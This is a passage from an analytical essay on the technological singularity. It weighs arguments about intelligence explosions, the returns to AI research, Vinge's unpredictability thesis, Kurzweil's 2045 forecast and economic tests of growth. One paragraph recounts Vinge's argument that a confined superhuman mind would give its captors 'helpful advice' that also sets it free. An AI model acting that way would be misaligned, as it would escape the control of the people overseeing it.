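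Thorstad's main positive argument is a version of the complexity brake, which he supports with evidence from other fields. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Research productivity in computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by spending far more on research.

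The chip example is less damaging than it sounds, because the return on research was still high even though ideas got much harder to find. An eighteenfold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same period, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings in transistor count. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill report roughly the same ratio for computing power per dollar.

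Whether a feedback loop speeds up or slows down depends on how many times the output doubles when research effort doubles, which economists call the returns to research effort, or r. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that doubling the quality of the software doubles the amount of research the AI can do. If r is 1, the next doubling needs twice as much research, but the AI can do twice as much, so it takes as long as the last one. If r is 2, the next doubling needs only about 1.4 times as much research and takes about 71% as long. If r is ½, it needs four times as much research and takes twice as long. Research gets harder in all three cases, but progress slows down only when r is ½.

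Thorstad knows that many models of an explosion already include diminishing returns, but he objects that even a small effect compounds over many cycles of self-improvement. In the simple model, this compounding doesn't prevent an explosion if r stays above 1, because r already accounts for it. But r may not stay above 1, and Chan and colleagues accept that it must eventually drop below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. The dispute is therefore about whether that happens before or after machines have far surpassed people.

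Thorstad also points to bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. This is a strong argument against anyone who expects an explosion while people still do an essential tenth of the research. The argument weakens as that share shrinks, since the limit rises to a hundredfold when only a hundredth remains. It also assumes that extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) allows some substitution between tasks. At the degree of substitution he assumes, automating nine-tenths of the tasks raises the ceiling on research output more than 350-fold, although AI gets near that ceiling only with an enormous supply of computing power.

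Thorstad's remaining objections concern physical limits and the returns on computing power. Limits exist, but they stop an explosion only if they are close, and Chalmers saw little reason to think that human brains are near the limit of possible intelligence. On computing power, Thorstad cites research showing that exponential increases have brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess and Go. The gains look linear largely because of the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so linear gains in rating are exponential gains in odds.

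### Measuring the returns

Researchers have begun to estimate r for AI itself, which is the kind of evidence Thorstad asked for. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range once AI did all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

The uncertainty is large. In two of the three areas, the range of plausible values extends below 1. The data also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to better software may have come from bigger computers, in which case the true r is lower. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, so the true r could also be higher.

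Most of these models also measure how much research a given amount of computing power can do, so Ord suggests that "labour explosion" would describe them better than "intelligence explosion". Tadepalli objects that, in such models, enough first-year students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

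Capability and efficiency both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, more and more AIs are held up by tasks that only people can do. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and each must exceed 1 for software alone to produce an explosion. He then ran simulations that varied the uncertain numbers, and 49% produced an explosion. The share was 0% in the fifth of the simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

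Tadepalli leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which could be the most important bottleneck. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu examined whether extra thinking can replace extra computing power, and got opposite results from two models. It largely can in one model, but hardly at all in the other, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI models. If the second model is right, more and better AI researchers would spend their time waiting for experiments to run.

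Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without growth in computing power or human labor. They measure ability by an index that combines many AI tests. They calculate that such acceleration would require each extra point on the index to make AI research at least 15% more productive, and that the actual figure has been around 9% since the launch of coding agents. They add that this figure has been rising, and the METR note says that a rapid and extended acceleration can't be ruled out.

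A figure of 9% is compatible with estimates of r above 1 because the two apply to different conditions. The 9% applies to a time when AI writes most of the code at leading companies but people still do essential parts of the research, whereas the estimates of r assume that AI does everything. Together they suggest that the loop is currently too weak to sustain an explosion, and that it may or may not become strong enough as AI takes over more of the work. This evidence falls far short of justifying Good's "unquestionably", but it also makes Thorstad's very low starting probability hard to defend.

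### What the definition does not require

Good defined his machine as better than people at all intellectual activities, but his argument uses only one of them, the design of machines. Chalmers pointed out that self-improvement needs just one ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming. Other abilities would grow explosively only to the extent that they depend on that ability, and he thought such dependence more plausible for science than for happiness. The process could even begin with a system well below human level if it could design a better one. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow progress, in the skills that AI research needs, from broad progress, in the skills that the rest of the economy needs. An AI could therefore go through an intelligence explosion and remain poor at plumbing or negotiation.

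The definition also doesn't require the future to be unknowable. People could watch and measure an explosion from start to finish, and Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly one might speed up. An explosion might well make forecasting harder, but that would be a consequence of it, not part of the definition.

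## Is it the point where prediction fails?

Vinge, unlike Good, made the failure of forecasting central to the idea. In the original version of his NASA symposium essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he called the arrival of greater-than-human minds "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". People have driven all progress so far, so forecasters can rely on what they know about people. Once greater minds drive progress, that knowledge no longer covers the most important actors.

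Vinge supported this with an analogy. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but humans can imagine the results of an action before taking it, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought machines running such simulations much faster still would make the future as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals.

Vinge ran into the problem as a writer. His 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!" is about a chimpanzee whose intelligence is raised to human level, but he never wrote the sequel he considered important, about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell told him that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. In a passage quoted in *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, Vinge concluded that history would reach a place "where extrapolation breaks down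 and new models must be applied".

Vinge (2005) explained in a conference talk why he chose the word "singularity". In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, and nothing has to become infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly, and what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". The corner of a V-shaped graph is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Someone who knew only the left arm would extend it downward and be wrong about everything past the corner. But the right arm is just as simple, and anyone who learned its slope could predict all of it. Other ways of forecasting may therefore still work when extrapolation fails.

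### What a weaker player can foresee

The main argument for unpredictability comes from chess. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, according to *Chess and Informatics*. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* argues that anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. So people who play worse than Deep Blue, including its programmers, can't predict all its moves.

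This argument is sound, but it proves less than it seems to. It applies only to people without machine help, since a second computer running the same program could predict the moves. Some moves are also predictable without help, because even an amateur can often see that a grandmaster has to recapture a piece. The argument also fails in very simple games such as noughts and crosses, which an adult who knows the game already plays perfectly, so no machine can play it better.

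Most importantly, someone who can't predict a stronger player's moves may still be able to predict the result. Suppose an amateur guesses a grandmaster's next move correctly half the time. The chance of guessing all the moves in a forty-move game is about one in a trillion, but the amateur can still be nearly certain of losing. In a passage quoted in the discussion of *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky writes that the more a superior player's move surprises him, the more confident he becomes that he will lose. A commenter pointed out that an opponent who moves at random is also unpredictable, but surprising moves from that opponent make the other player more likely to win.

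*Vingean uncertainty* turns these two cases into a thought experiment. At each turn, a player writes down the probability of every move that Deep Blue might make. The player then faces a machine that picks its moves at random with those probabilities. On any given turn, the player's forecast is the same for both opponents, but the player expects to lose to Deep Blue and to do much better against the random machine. An unexpected move from Deep Blue is probably one whose strength the player missed, while an unexpected move from the random machine is probably a blunder. The player's confidence about the result therefore comes from knowing what Deep Blue's programmers designed it to achieve and how good it is at that, rather than from forecasting its moves.

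### Three claims in one definition

"Prediction fails" can mean three different things.

| Claim | Against a far stronger chess player | After superhuman minds arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Total ignorance | Nobody can say anything about the game | No forecast deserves more confidence than any other |
| Hidden details | The weaker player can't foresee the moves but expects to lose | People can't foresee what the minds will do but can foresee some of the results |
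| Lower reliability | The weaker player's guesses are wrong more often than they would be against an equal | Forecasts still work, but less well than before |

The Deep Blue argument supports the claim about hidden details, but not the claim of total ignorance, which *Vingean uncertainty* explicitly rejects. Not all predictions have to become less reliable, either. As a chess program improves, its next move gets harder to predict, but its victory gets easier.

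Vinge moved between these claims. In 1993, he wrote that science fiction writers' most careful extrapolations now led to "the unknowable". Five years later, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to debate the idea, and 13 commented, according to his *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. In his replies, Vinge observed that they objected most often to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. Earlier critics had mostly doubted that anyone could build a human-level machine.

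Vinge then restated his thesis as the claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this mild claim still very credible. He still intuitively favored the strong version, but admitted that he had no decisive argument for it and that a more level-headed view had come to seem more plausible. He could imagine a superhuman whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's but whose intuition was extraordinarily good.

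Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", "though he for some reason still likes to use that word". But in the email discussion among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hanson complained that Vinge now seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Few people would dispute this milder claim, and it is too vague to be much use as a definition.

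### From the chessboard to the world

The forecast that the amateur will lose depends on conditions that may not hold outside chess. The rules of chess define winning and limit what the stronger player can do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of a novice who can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. A superhuman mind acting in the world might have no such limits, and people might not know its aims. If several such minds competed, people would be more like an amateur watching two grandmasters, with no idea which will win.

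Some predictions about a superhuman mind don't require knowing its aims. *Vingean uncertainty* describes people finding an alien machine full of superconducting cables. They could infer that its makers wanted to move electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Since energy is useful for almost any purpose, it is reasonable to guess that superhuman minds would want it too.

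Hal Finney, a participant in the 1998 debate, addressed the common comparison that people are to superhumans as insects are to people. Butterflies often escape capture by avoiding large animals, including humans, and fleas and cockroaches thrive in human homes. These insects' instincts amount to a crude model of the human behavior that matters to them. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict some simple things about superhumans without understanding their thoughts.

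The comparison with insects shows that a huge gap in intelligence doesn't make every prediction impossible, but it is less comforting than it sounds. Insects got their instincts through natural selection, as a great many insects with worse instincts died. People facing superhuman minds for the first time would have no such history.

### A horizon that moves

In the 1998 debate, Michael Lorrey objected that the point where prediction fails would keep receding. He took the singularity to be the limit of what a given person can foresee, and he expected technology to amplify people's intelligence so that they could see further ahead. He concluded that the singularity "is ALWAYS in the future. It will NEVER be reached." Moravec had rejected the word "singularity" in 1982 for much the same reason.

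If people can make useful forecasts about technology twenty years ahead, their horizon is 2046 in 2026 and 2056 in 2036. If change becomes so fast that they can forecast only five years ahead, the horizon is much closer, but they still never reach it. A definition based on this horizon describes a world that gets harder to plan for, but it doesn't identify a turning point.

Vinge answered three days later. He agreed that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon. But he kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, which people could not absorb as they had absorbed earlier inventions. He also objected that a horizon implies the same person keeps walking toward it, which might not be true. An embryo grows into a child, for example, but Vinge thought that change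 too large for the horizon metaphor. His answer covers people who stay as they are and people who change beyond recognition, but there might be no singularity for someone who improves gradually and remains the same person.

Legg (1998) quotes a simpler reply from another participant, den Otter, that the singularity is a real event at a fixed time if it begins when superintelligence emerges. This solves the problem, and Vinge's own definition already names such a cause. But it makes the failure of prediction an expected effect of the singularity. If superintelligence arrived and forecasters did fairly well afterward, the singularity would still have happened.

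### Ordinary unpredictability

A contributor to *Re: The Singularity*, another online discussion from that period, said that people in 1798 couldn't predict 1898, and people in 1898 couldn't predict 1998. Unpredictability also doesn't require a mind. AI Impacts calculates that the uncertainty in a pinball's position grows about fivefold with every bounce. After twelve bounces, an initial error the width of an atom has grown 244 million times, to a couple of centimeters, which is about the size of the disks the ball bounces off.

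If the singularity were merely a time past which forecasts fail, history would be full of singularities. Vinge's phrase "less understandable" suggests a narrower definition, because understanding something is different from predicting it. Physicists understand a pinball's motion very well but still can't predict it, while an amateur can predict that Deep Blue will win without understanding the moves that produce the win. An educated person from 1798 couldn't have predicted the railways of 1898, but could have understood them after an explanation. Vinge makes the more distinctive claim that no explanation would be enough to make the world of superhuman minds clear to an ordinary person.

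Damien Sullivan raised a difficulty with that claim in the 1998 debate. He had heard that no single person fully understood a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. He argued that companies already produced things too complicated for any one mind, and that in this sense the singularity had already happened. Vinge recalled that someone in the audience in 1982 had said it happened centuries earlier. No one person can fully understand a large organization, but people designed all its parts and can explain them to one another. It is an open question whether a superhuman mind's work would divide into parts that people could understand.

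### Good, bad or unknowable

If people can know nothing about what follows the singularity, they can't know whether it will be wonderful or terrible. They could still say that extinction is possible, but not that it is likely, and they would have no reason to think any precaution would help. In a line Hanson quoted to Vinge, Sandberg compared talk of the unknowable to the way religious believers end an inquiry by invoking the will of God.

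Vinge himself made claims about what would follow the singularity. In the 1993 essay, he asked how bad the era after it could be, answered "pretty bad", and named human extinction as one possibility. He also argued that people could not keep a superhuman mind confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over the years, they would surely come up with "helpful advice" for their captors that would also set them free. Like the chess example, this is a prediction of the outcome without the steps that lead to it. In 1998, he called speculation about superhumans a matter of life and death if the change came slowly enough for people to influence it. This assumes that such speculation can sometimes be right.

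At the end of the essay, however, he wrote that the new era would be too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil. His reason was another prediction, that minds able to merge, copy parts of themselves and change size would no longer be the separate individuals that ordinary morality assumes.

In Yudkowsky's terms, these objections refute the strong claim of the Event Horizon school, that the future after the singularity cannot be predicted at all, but not its core claim, that this future will be different in kind. The two claims are inconsistent, because the core claim is itself a prediction about what follows the singularity.

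### Why Vinge could still give a date

Vinge gave a range of dates for the event, 2005 to 2030, and also denied that anyone can foresee what follows it. These claims are consistent because estimating the date only requires predicting the period before superhuman minds arrive, when people are still doing the work and the old models still apply.

Vinge based his range largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop expected computers to match the raw power of the brain between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while another suspected they might fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion. If computing power doubled every two years, closing the first gap would take 20 years and closing the second about 66. Vinge thought that if the larger figure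 was right, hardware progress might level off and the singularity might never come.

The date gets harder to forecast near the boundary, because machines that already do much of the research could break the old trends before any of them surpasses people. A wide range was also wise because experts are generally overconfident, as Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) found when they examined five famous AI predictions.

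In 1998, Vinge named some signs to watch for. One possible obstacle was that the effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each tenfold increase in hardware would bring the same fixed gain. In that case, large software projects would keep failing. But if designers of very powerful systems turned from conventional software engineering to "non-deterministic, biological approaches", he thought the singularity was probably on its way. Trained neural networks fit that description well. As of December 2026, his range has four years left.

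## Does accelerating progress lead to a special point?

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, defined the Singularity by how fast and how deeply technology changes human life, whereas Vinge defined it by the new kind of mind behind the change. Kurzweil also described it as the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth, when technology appears to expand at infinite speed. He added that growth would stay finite and that only people who had not merged with their machines would experience a break in history.

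Neither description specifies how fast progress must be. Technology has advanced faster and faster for centuries, so people in almost any period could have called their own unusually rapid. Acceleration singles out one period only if it leads to a point that differs from all earlier ones.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil based his forecast on a general claim about evolution, which he applied to both living things and technology. He set it out in an essay, *the Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), and Sandberg reproduces its main steps:

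- Each stage of evolution uses the methods that earlier stages produced, so progress speeds up exponentially.
- As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially.
- Any particular method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, and a new method then continues the growth.

In 2005, Kurzweil estimated that the rate of fundamental technical innovation doubles every decade, and that the power of information technology doubles about every year. The ten-year doubling is the basis for his figure of 20,000 years' worth of progress in the 21st century. (A smooth doubling gives nearer 15,000 years at the pace of 2000.)

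One of Kurzweil's examples shows why experts underestimate exponential growth. In 1990, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many doubted that anyone could finish it in 15 years. At a constant pace, the job would have taken 10,000 years. If the yearly output doubles every year, the total passes the whole genome in the fourteenth year. In 2003, researchers announced that they had finished. But Kurzweil chose a technology that fits his law, and others don't, such as crewed jet aircraft, whose speed record dates from 1976.

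In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept the law, the date of 2045 and the disclaimer about infinity. The main change is his definition of the Singularity, which is now an event in which people merge with AI by extending their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. His 2005 book already included this merger but defined the Singularity mainly by the pace of change. The two definitions need not give the same date, because people could merge with machines gradually, or technology could advance rapidly without any merger.

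In 2024, he wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, which is a doubling every 16 months. At the yearly doubling he gave in 2005, it would have bought about 260,000 times as much. The comparison is rough, because his 2005 figure covered speed, capacity and bandwidth as well as price. Still, his law implies that doubling times should get shorter, and his own figures don't show this.

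### Three growth curves

Whether acceleration leads to a special point depends on the kind of acceleration. Sandberg discusses a simple equation that covers the main cases:

dx/dt = g·x^φ

Here x is the level of technology, and dx/dt is the amount it gains per year. The constant g sets the overall speed. The exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly existing technology helps to produce more. The table uses a starting value of x = 1 and g = 0.1 per year.

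| Years elapsed | φ = 0 (linear) | φ = 1 (exponential) | φ = 2 (hyperbolic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.7 | infinite |
| 20 | 3 | 7.4 | no value |

When φ is 0, existing technology doesn't help, and x gains 0.1 every year. When φ is 1, the yearly gain is proportional to x, so x doubles every 6.9 years forever. When φ is 2, doubling x makes the yearly gain four times as large. After t years, x = 1/(1 − 0.1t). The doublings take 5 years, then 2½, then 1¼, and so on, so infinitely many fit into ten years.

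Only the hyperbolic curve has a singular date, when x becomes infinite, and forecasters get the same date whenever they measure x. Measurements in year 5 and year 9 would both put it in year 10. Any φ above 1 gives such a date, although it may be distant. With φ at 1.1, x becomes infinite after 100 years. In an AI system that does all its own research, φ is above 1 when the returns to research effort, r, are above 1.

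Kurzweil's law falls between the exponential and hyperbolic cases. If x grows by 10% a year at first and the growth rate doubles every decade, x reaches about 3 × 10^19 after 50 years, but it is finite on every date. This is double exponential growth. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil said it was hard to justify an exponent above 1 on theoretical grounds. He preferred growth proportional to x times the logarithm of x, which gives a double exponential.

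Sandberg shows that a small change to an equation of this kind, squaring a logarithm, is enough to produce a true singularity. He also questions Kurzweil's assumption that computing resources grow at a steady exponential rate regardless of how knowledge grows. If more knowledge also brought more resources, as it presumably would, Kurzweil's model would reach infinity at a finite date.

No physical quantity can become infinite, so something must interrupt the growth first. World population is the best example. Larger populations contain more inventors, and in poor societies each invention allows more people to survive, so for a long time the growth rate rose with the number of people. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to the historical figures. Their paper in *Science* was titled "Doomsday: Friday 13 November, A.D. 2026", after the day on which the formula predicted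 an infinite population. According to Sandberg, population stopped following the curve around 1970.

Some economists have rejected any φ above 1 because infinite knowledge is impossible, but Sandberg replies that a model need not hold forever to be useful. For example, a hyperbola described population well for a long time. The date at which it reached infinity implied that the pattern would have to break before then, but not how it would break or what would come next.

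### "Always near"

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that an exponential curve has no special point in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his blog The Technium. Such a curve seems to shoot upward at the right-hand edge of a graph, wherever that edge is. If something grows continuously at 10% a year, a graph of its first 100 years looks nearly flat until about year 80 and then rises steeply. On a graph of the first 200 years, the steep part starts around year 180, and the value at year 100 is less than a ten-thousandth of the graph's height. Kelly concluded that the singularity is near at every point on the curve, and that the idea is therefore meaningless. He posted the essay in 2006 and again twenty years later, because he thought people were still under the same illusion.

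An exponential curve has no knee, so each generation can see one in its own time. In a 2005 book, Kurzweil wrote that the trends were beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes noticeable. In a 2024 book, he wrote that the sharply steepening part had begun in the early 2020s.

Kelly also criticized one of Kurzweil's charts, which plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer against the time until the next milestone. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points fall roughly on a straight line. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the present, the singularity seemed to be happening then. Kelly added that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and found the singularity due that year.

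In his May 2006 reply, Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". The chart measures time backward from the present on a logarithmic scale, so the present is infinitely far along the axis. He said the chart was meant only to show that major changes have come faster and faster.

Even that conclusion is shaky. Two billion years passed between the origin of life and the first complex cells, and 14 years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. In both cases, the gap is about half the time from the earlier event to the present. Milestones spaced like this cluster near the present, but a historian in any century who listed recent events in more detail than old ones would find the same pattern, a bias Sandberg warns about. Kurzweil combined 15 lists by different authors to show that his own choices didn't matter, but those authors all lived at about the same time.

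Kurzweil agreed with Kelly on the main point. He accepted that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere, that the singularity is "not a discrete event" and that it does not involve infinity. But the curve's effect on the world changes. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 20,000 and then 40,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the same doubling took the network from 10 million computers to 20 million and then 40 million, and it changed how people lived.

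This is a good answer, but it makes the special point depend on something other than the curve. In a parable from Kurzweil's 2005 book, lily pads cover less than 1% of a lake, and seven doublings later they cover all of it. The day the lake fills depends on its size, and in a lake twice as large it would come one doubling later. An exponential trend can therefore give a date for the singularity only if someone also says how much technology is enough, and why.

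### What fixes 2045?

Kurzweil's threshold is an amount of computing. Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, wrote that the machine intelligence created in 2045 will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs how he arrived at the date:

1. All living human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations per second.
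2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second, and the world will spend $1 trillion a year on computing. The computers made each year will then match all human brains.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second, so the computers made each year will exceed all human brains a billionfold.

Kurzweil decided that the early 2030s would not be the Singularity, because human intelligence would not yet have expanded profoundly enough. AI Impacts objects that he doesn't explain why exceeding humanity's intelligence a billionfold would be profound and disruptive but matching it every year would not. The billionfold figure might serve as an upper limit, a level by which something drastic should surely have happened, but it doesn't identify a particular event.

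Kurzweil's date also requires computing to improve faster than he has reported. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 calculations per second for the same money takes about 30 doublings. To fit them into some 14 years, computing would have to double every five or six months, but in 2024 Kurzweil reported a doubling time of 16 months. At that rate, 30 doublings take 40 years, which would move his threshold from the mid-2040s to the early 2070s.

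Kurzweil has changed the threshold instead. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* quotes him as saying that people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. In the 2024 book, he expects them to extend their minds "many millions-fold by 2045". That amount was supposed to determine the date, yet the date has stayed the same. He may still be right that life in 2045 will be unrecognizable, but the exponential trend alone gives no reason to choose that year over 2035 or 2060.

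### Overtaking without acceleration

Human ability is a more natural threshold than a billionfold increase, and progress doesn't have to accelerate to reach it. Sandberg calls this a "linear takeover". Suppose people stay at 100 on some scale of ability, while machines start at 20 and gain 2 points a year. The machines overtake people after 40 years, with no change in their rate of progress.

People could still be surprised when machines pass the human level. Sandberg formalizes Yudkowsky's suggestion that people are much better at noticing differences near the human level than far below it. If nearly everyone scores between 95 and 105, the machines seem hopeless for more than 37 years and then pass the whole human range in five years. Sandberg also cites Vinge's remark that computers will probably be as smart as humans, "but only briefly".

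Kelly's objection doesn't apply to a linear takeover, which happens when machines pass the human level, whatever the shape of the curve. But this definition needs a scale that can rank machines and people together, which may not exist. It also assumes that the human level stays fixed. If people extend their minds with AI, as Kurzweil expects, the human score rises along with the machines' score, and machines may never overtake people.

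### S-shaped curves

Many things that seem to grow exponentially are in the early part of an S-shaped, or logistic, curve. Growth speeds up until the quantity reaches half its maximum and then slows down. For example, if x starts at 1, grows by about 10% a year at first and has a ceiling of 100, it reaches 2.67 after ten years, compared with 2.72 for pure exponential growth. That difference would be too small to detect in most real data. After 46 years, x is 50, while exponential growth would give 99. After 80 years, x is 97, while exponential growth would give nearly 3,000.

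The physicist Theodore Modis applied such a curve to the history of the universe. He combined many lists of major events into 28 milestones and estimated how much each had increased complexity. According to Sandberg, the best fit was a logistic curve with the present about halfway up, where change is fastest. Kurzweil replotted the same data and found innovation doubling every decade. Modis replied by criticizing Kurzweil's method and the assumption that technology keeps accelerating.

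The data can't settle this dispute. Nobody can locate the ceiling of a logistic curve from its early part, and almost any curve can easily be fitted to a long list of milestones. Sandberg gives the example of Gerald Hawkins, who calculated from five data points that human "mindsteps" would converge in 2053. He also cites D. J. LePoire, who fitted logistic curves to the history of physics and found a midpoint in 1925, which would put the turning point in physics about a century ago.

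Both sides accept that exponential growth will end. Sandberg points out that even a civilization expanding at the speed of light gains volume only with the cube of time, which is eventually far slower than any exponential. Kurzweil wrote that his law will hold until intelligence has nearly saturated the matter and energy in this part of the universe, so his curve must eventually flatten too. He and Modis disagree about how high the limit is. If it is far above the human level, progress could follow an S-curve and still lead to superintelligence.

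A logistic curve has a special point, the moment of fastest growth, which the Extropians called the singularity. But people could confirm that they had passed it only after growth had slowed.

### What economists mean by a singularity

Economists define the singularity by what happens to output, which statisticians already measure. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, list several ways in which AI could affect growth. It could lower the growth rate, or raise it permanently, as the Industrial Revolution did when it took growth from near zero to a little over 2% a year. Or it could cause one of two kinds of "growth explosion", a distinction they take from Aghion, Jones and Jones:

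- In a Type I explosion, the growth rate keeps rising without limit, but output is finite on every date.
- In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

Ordinary exponential growth is neither Type I nor Type II, because its growth rate is constant. Kurzweil's double exponential is Type I, and the hyperbola is Type II. These definitions are clear enough to test, at least in part. Type II can't literally happen, and nobody can observe a growth rate rising forever, so in practice economists look for the early stages of either.

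Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, describe the same kind of bottleneck in the whole economy that Thorstad sees in AI research. Growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". If computers become a million times better at accounting but haircuts take as long as ever, haircuts will take up a growing share of spending, and total growth will slow toward the rate at which hairdressing improves.

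The economist William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defines the Singularity as a boundary after which improvements in computing and AI cascade through the economy and growth rises sharply. Between 1940 and 2014, the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year, but economic growth did not rise sharply. He argues this is because an economy also needs labor, energy and materials, and people can't eat electronic output.

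In his model, the outcome depends on how easily information can replace everything else. Suppose the price of information halves. If people respond by buying more than twice as much, they spend more on it, and the fast-improving information sector comes to dominate the economy. If they buy less than twice as much, its share shrinks, and further improvements eventually make almost no difference. Easy substitution by consumers can raise growth only to the rate of the information sector. For growth to increase without bound, producers must be able to substitute information for labor and other inputs.

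Nordhaus tested the consumer side with American data on 89 categories of spending from 1929 to 2012. The goods whose prices fell fastest tended to lose share of spending, whereas they should have gained share if information were coming to dominate consumption.

The latest version of his paper is from 2021. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two of the paper's tests on the production side. Productivity growth should speed up as a singularity approaches, but it was slowing. Capital owners' share of income should approach 100%, since machines would do nearly all the work. One participant counts seven tests, five of which fail and two of which point to a singularity more than a century away.

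These results are evidence against an approaching economic singularity as of the 2010s. They are weaker evidence about the future, because Nordhaus published them before ChatGPT, and substitution may become much easier once AI can do most cognitive work. A sudden change would also have precedents. Sandberg reports Hanson's finding that a series of exponential periods fits the history of the world economy better than one hyperbola. Output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Another jump of similar size would shorten the doubling time to between nine and sixteen days. Hanson's series contains only two jumps, but neither would have been preceded by the steady acceleration that most of Nordhaus's tests are meant to detect.

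An economic singularity and the arrival of machines that surpass people are separate events. Nordhaus cites Herbert Simon, the AI pioneer and later Nobel laureate in economics, who predicted in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can do but expected no great acceleration in productivity. Nordhaus thinks Simon was wrong about productivity, because machines that could do everything could replace labor everywhere. Simon's two predictions are still consistent if such machines are expensive, or if energy and materials remain scarce.

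## Is "smarter" a single scale?

A linear takeover puts machines and people on the same scale of ability, as do Chalmers's machine that is 10% more intelligent than its designer and Allen and Greaves's phrase "smarter and smarter machines". If no such scale exists, these claims need rewording, and some may not hold once reworded.

### Rank, distance and ratio

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race, for example, show who beat whom but not by how much.

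An interval scale also lets people compare differences. The step from 10°C to 20°C is the same size as the step from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is only the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, so the ratio depends on the scale.

A ratio scale has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. Length, weight and time are ratio scales.

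| Claim | Scale it needs |
|---|---|
| Machines will be smarter than people | Ordinal |
| Machines will be as far above people as people are above dogs | Interval |
| A machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer | Ratio |
| Machines will be "orders of magnitude more intelligent" than people, as Thorstad states the hypothesis he attacks | Ratio |

Writers on the singularity often make comparisons with animals, as Vinge does with the lower animals and Chalmers with a mouse. Suppose dogs score 10 on some scale and people score 100, and someone predicts a machine that is as much smarter than people as people are than dogs. The machine scores 190 if "as much" refers to the difference, and 1,000 if it refers to the ratio. If the scale is only ordinal, the scores show nothing but the order, so scores of 10, 100 and 101 are equivalent to 1, 2 and a million, and the prediction means only that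 the machine will be smarter than people.

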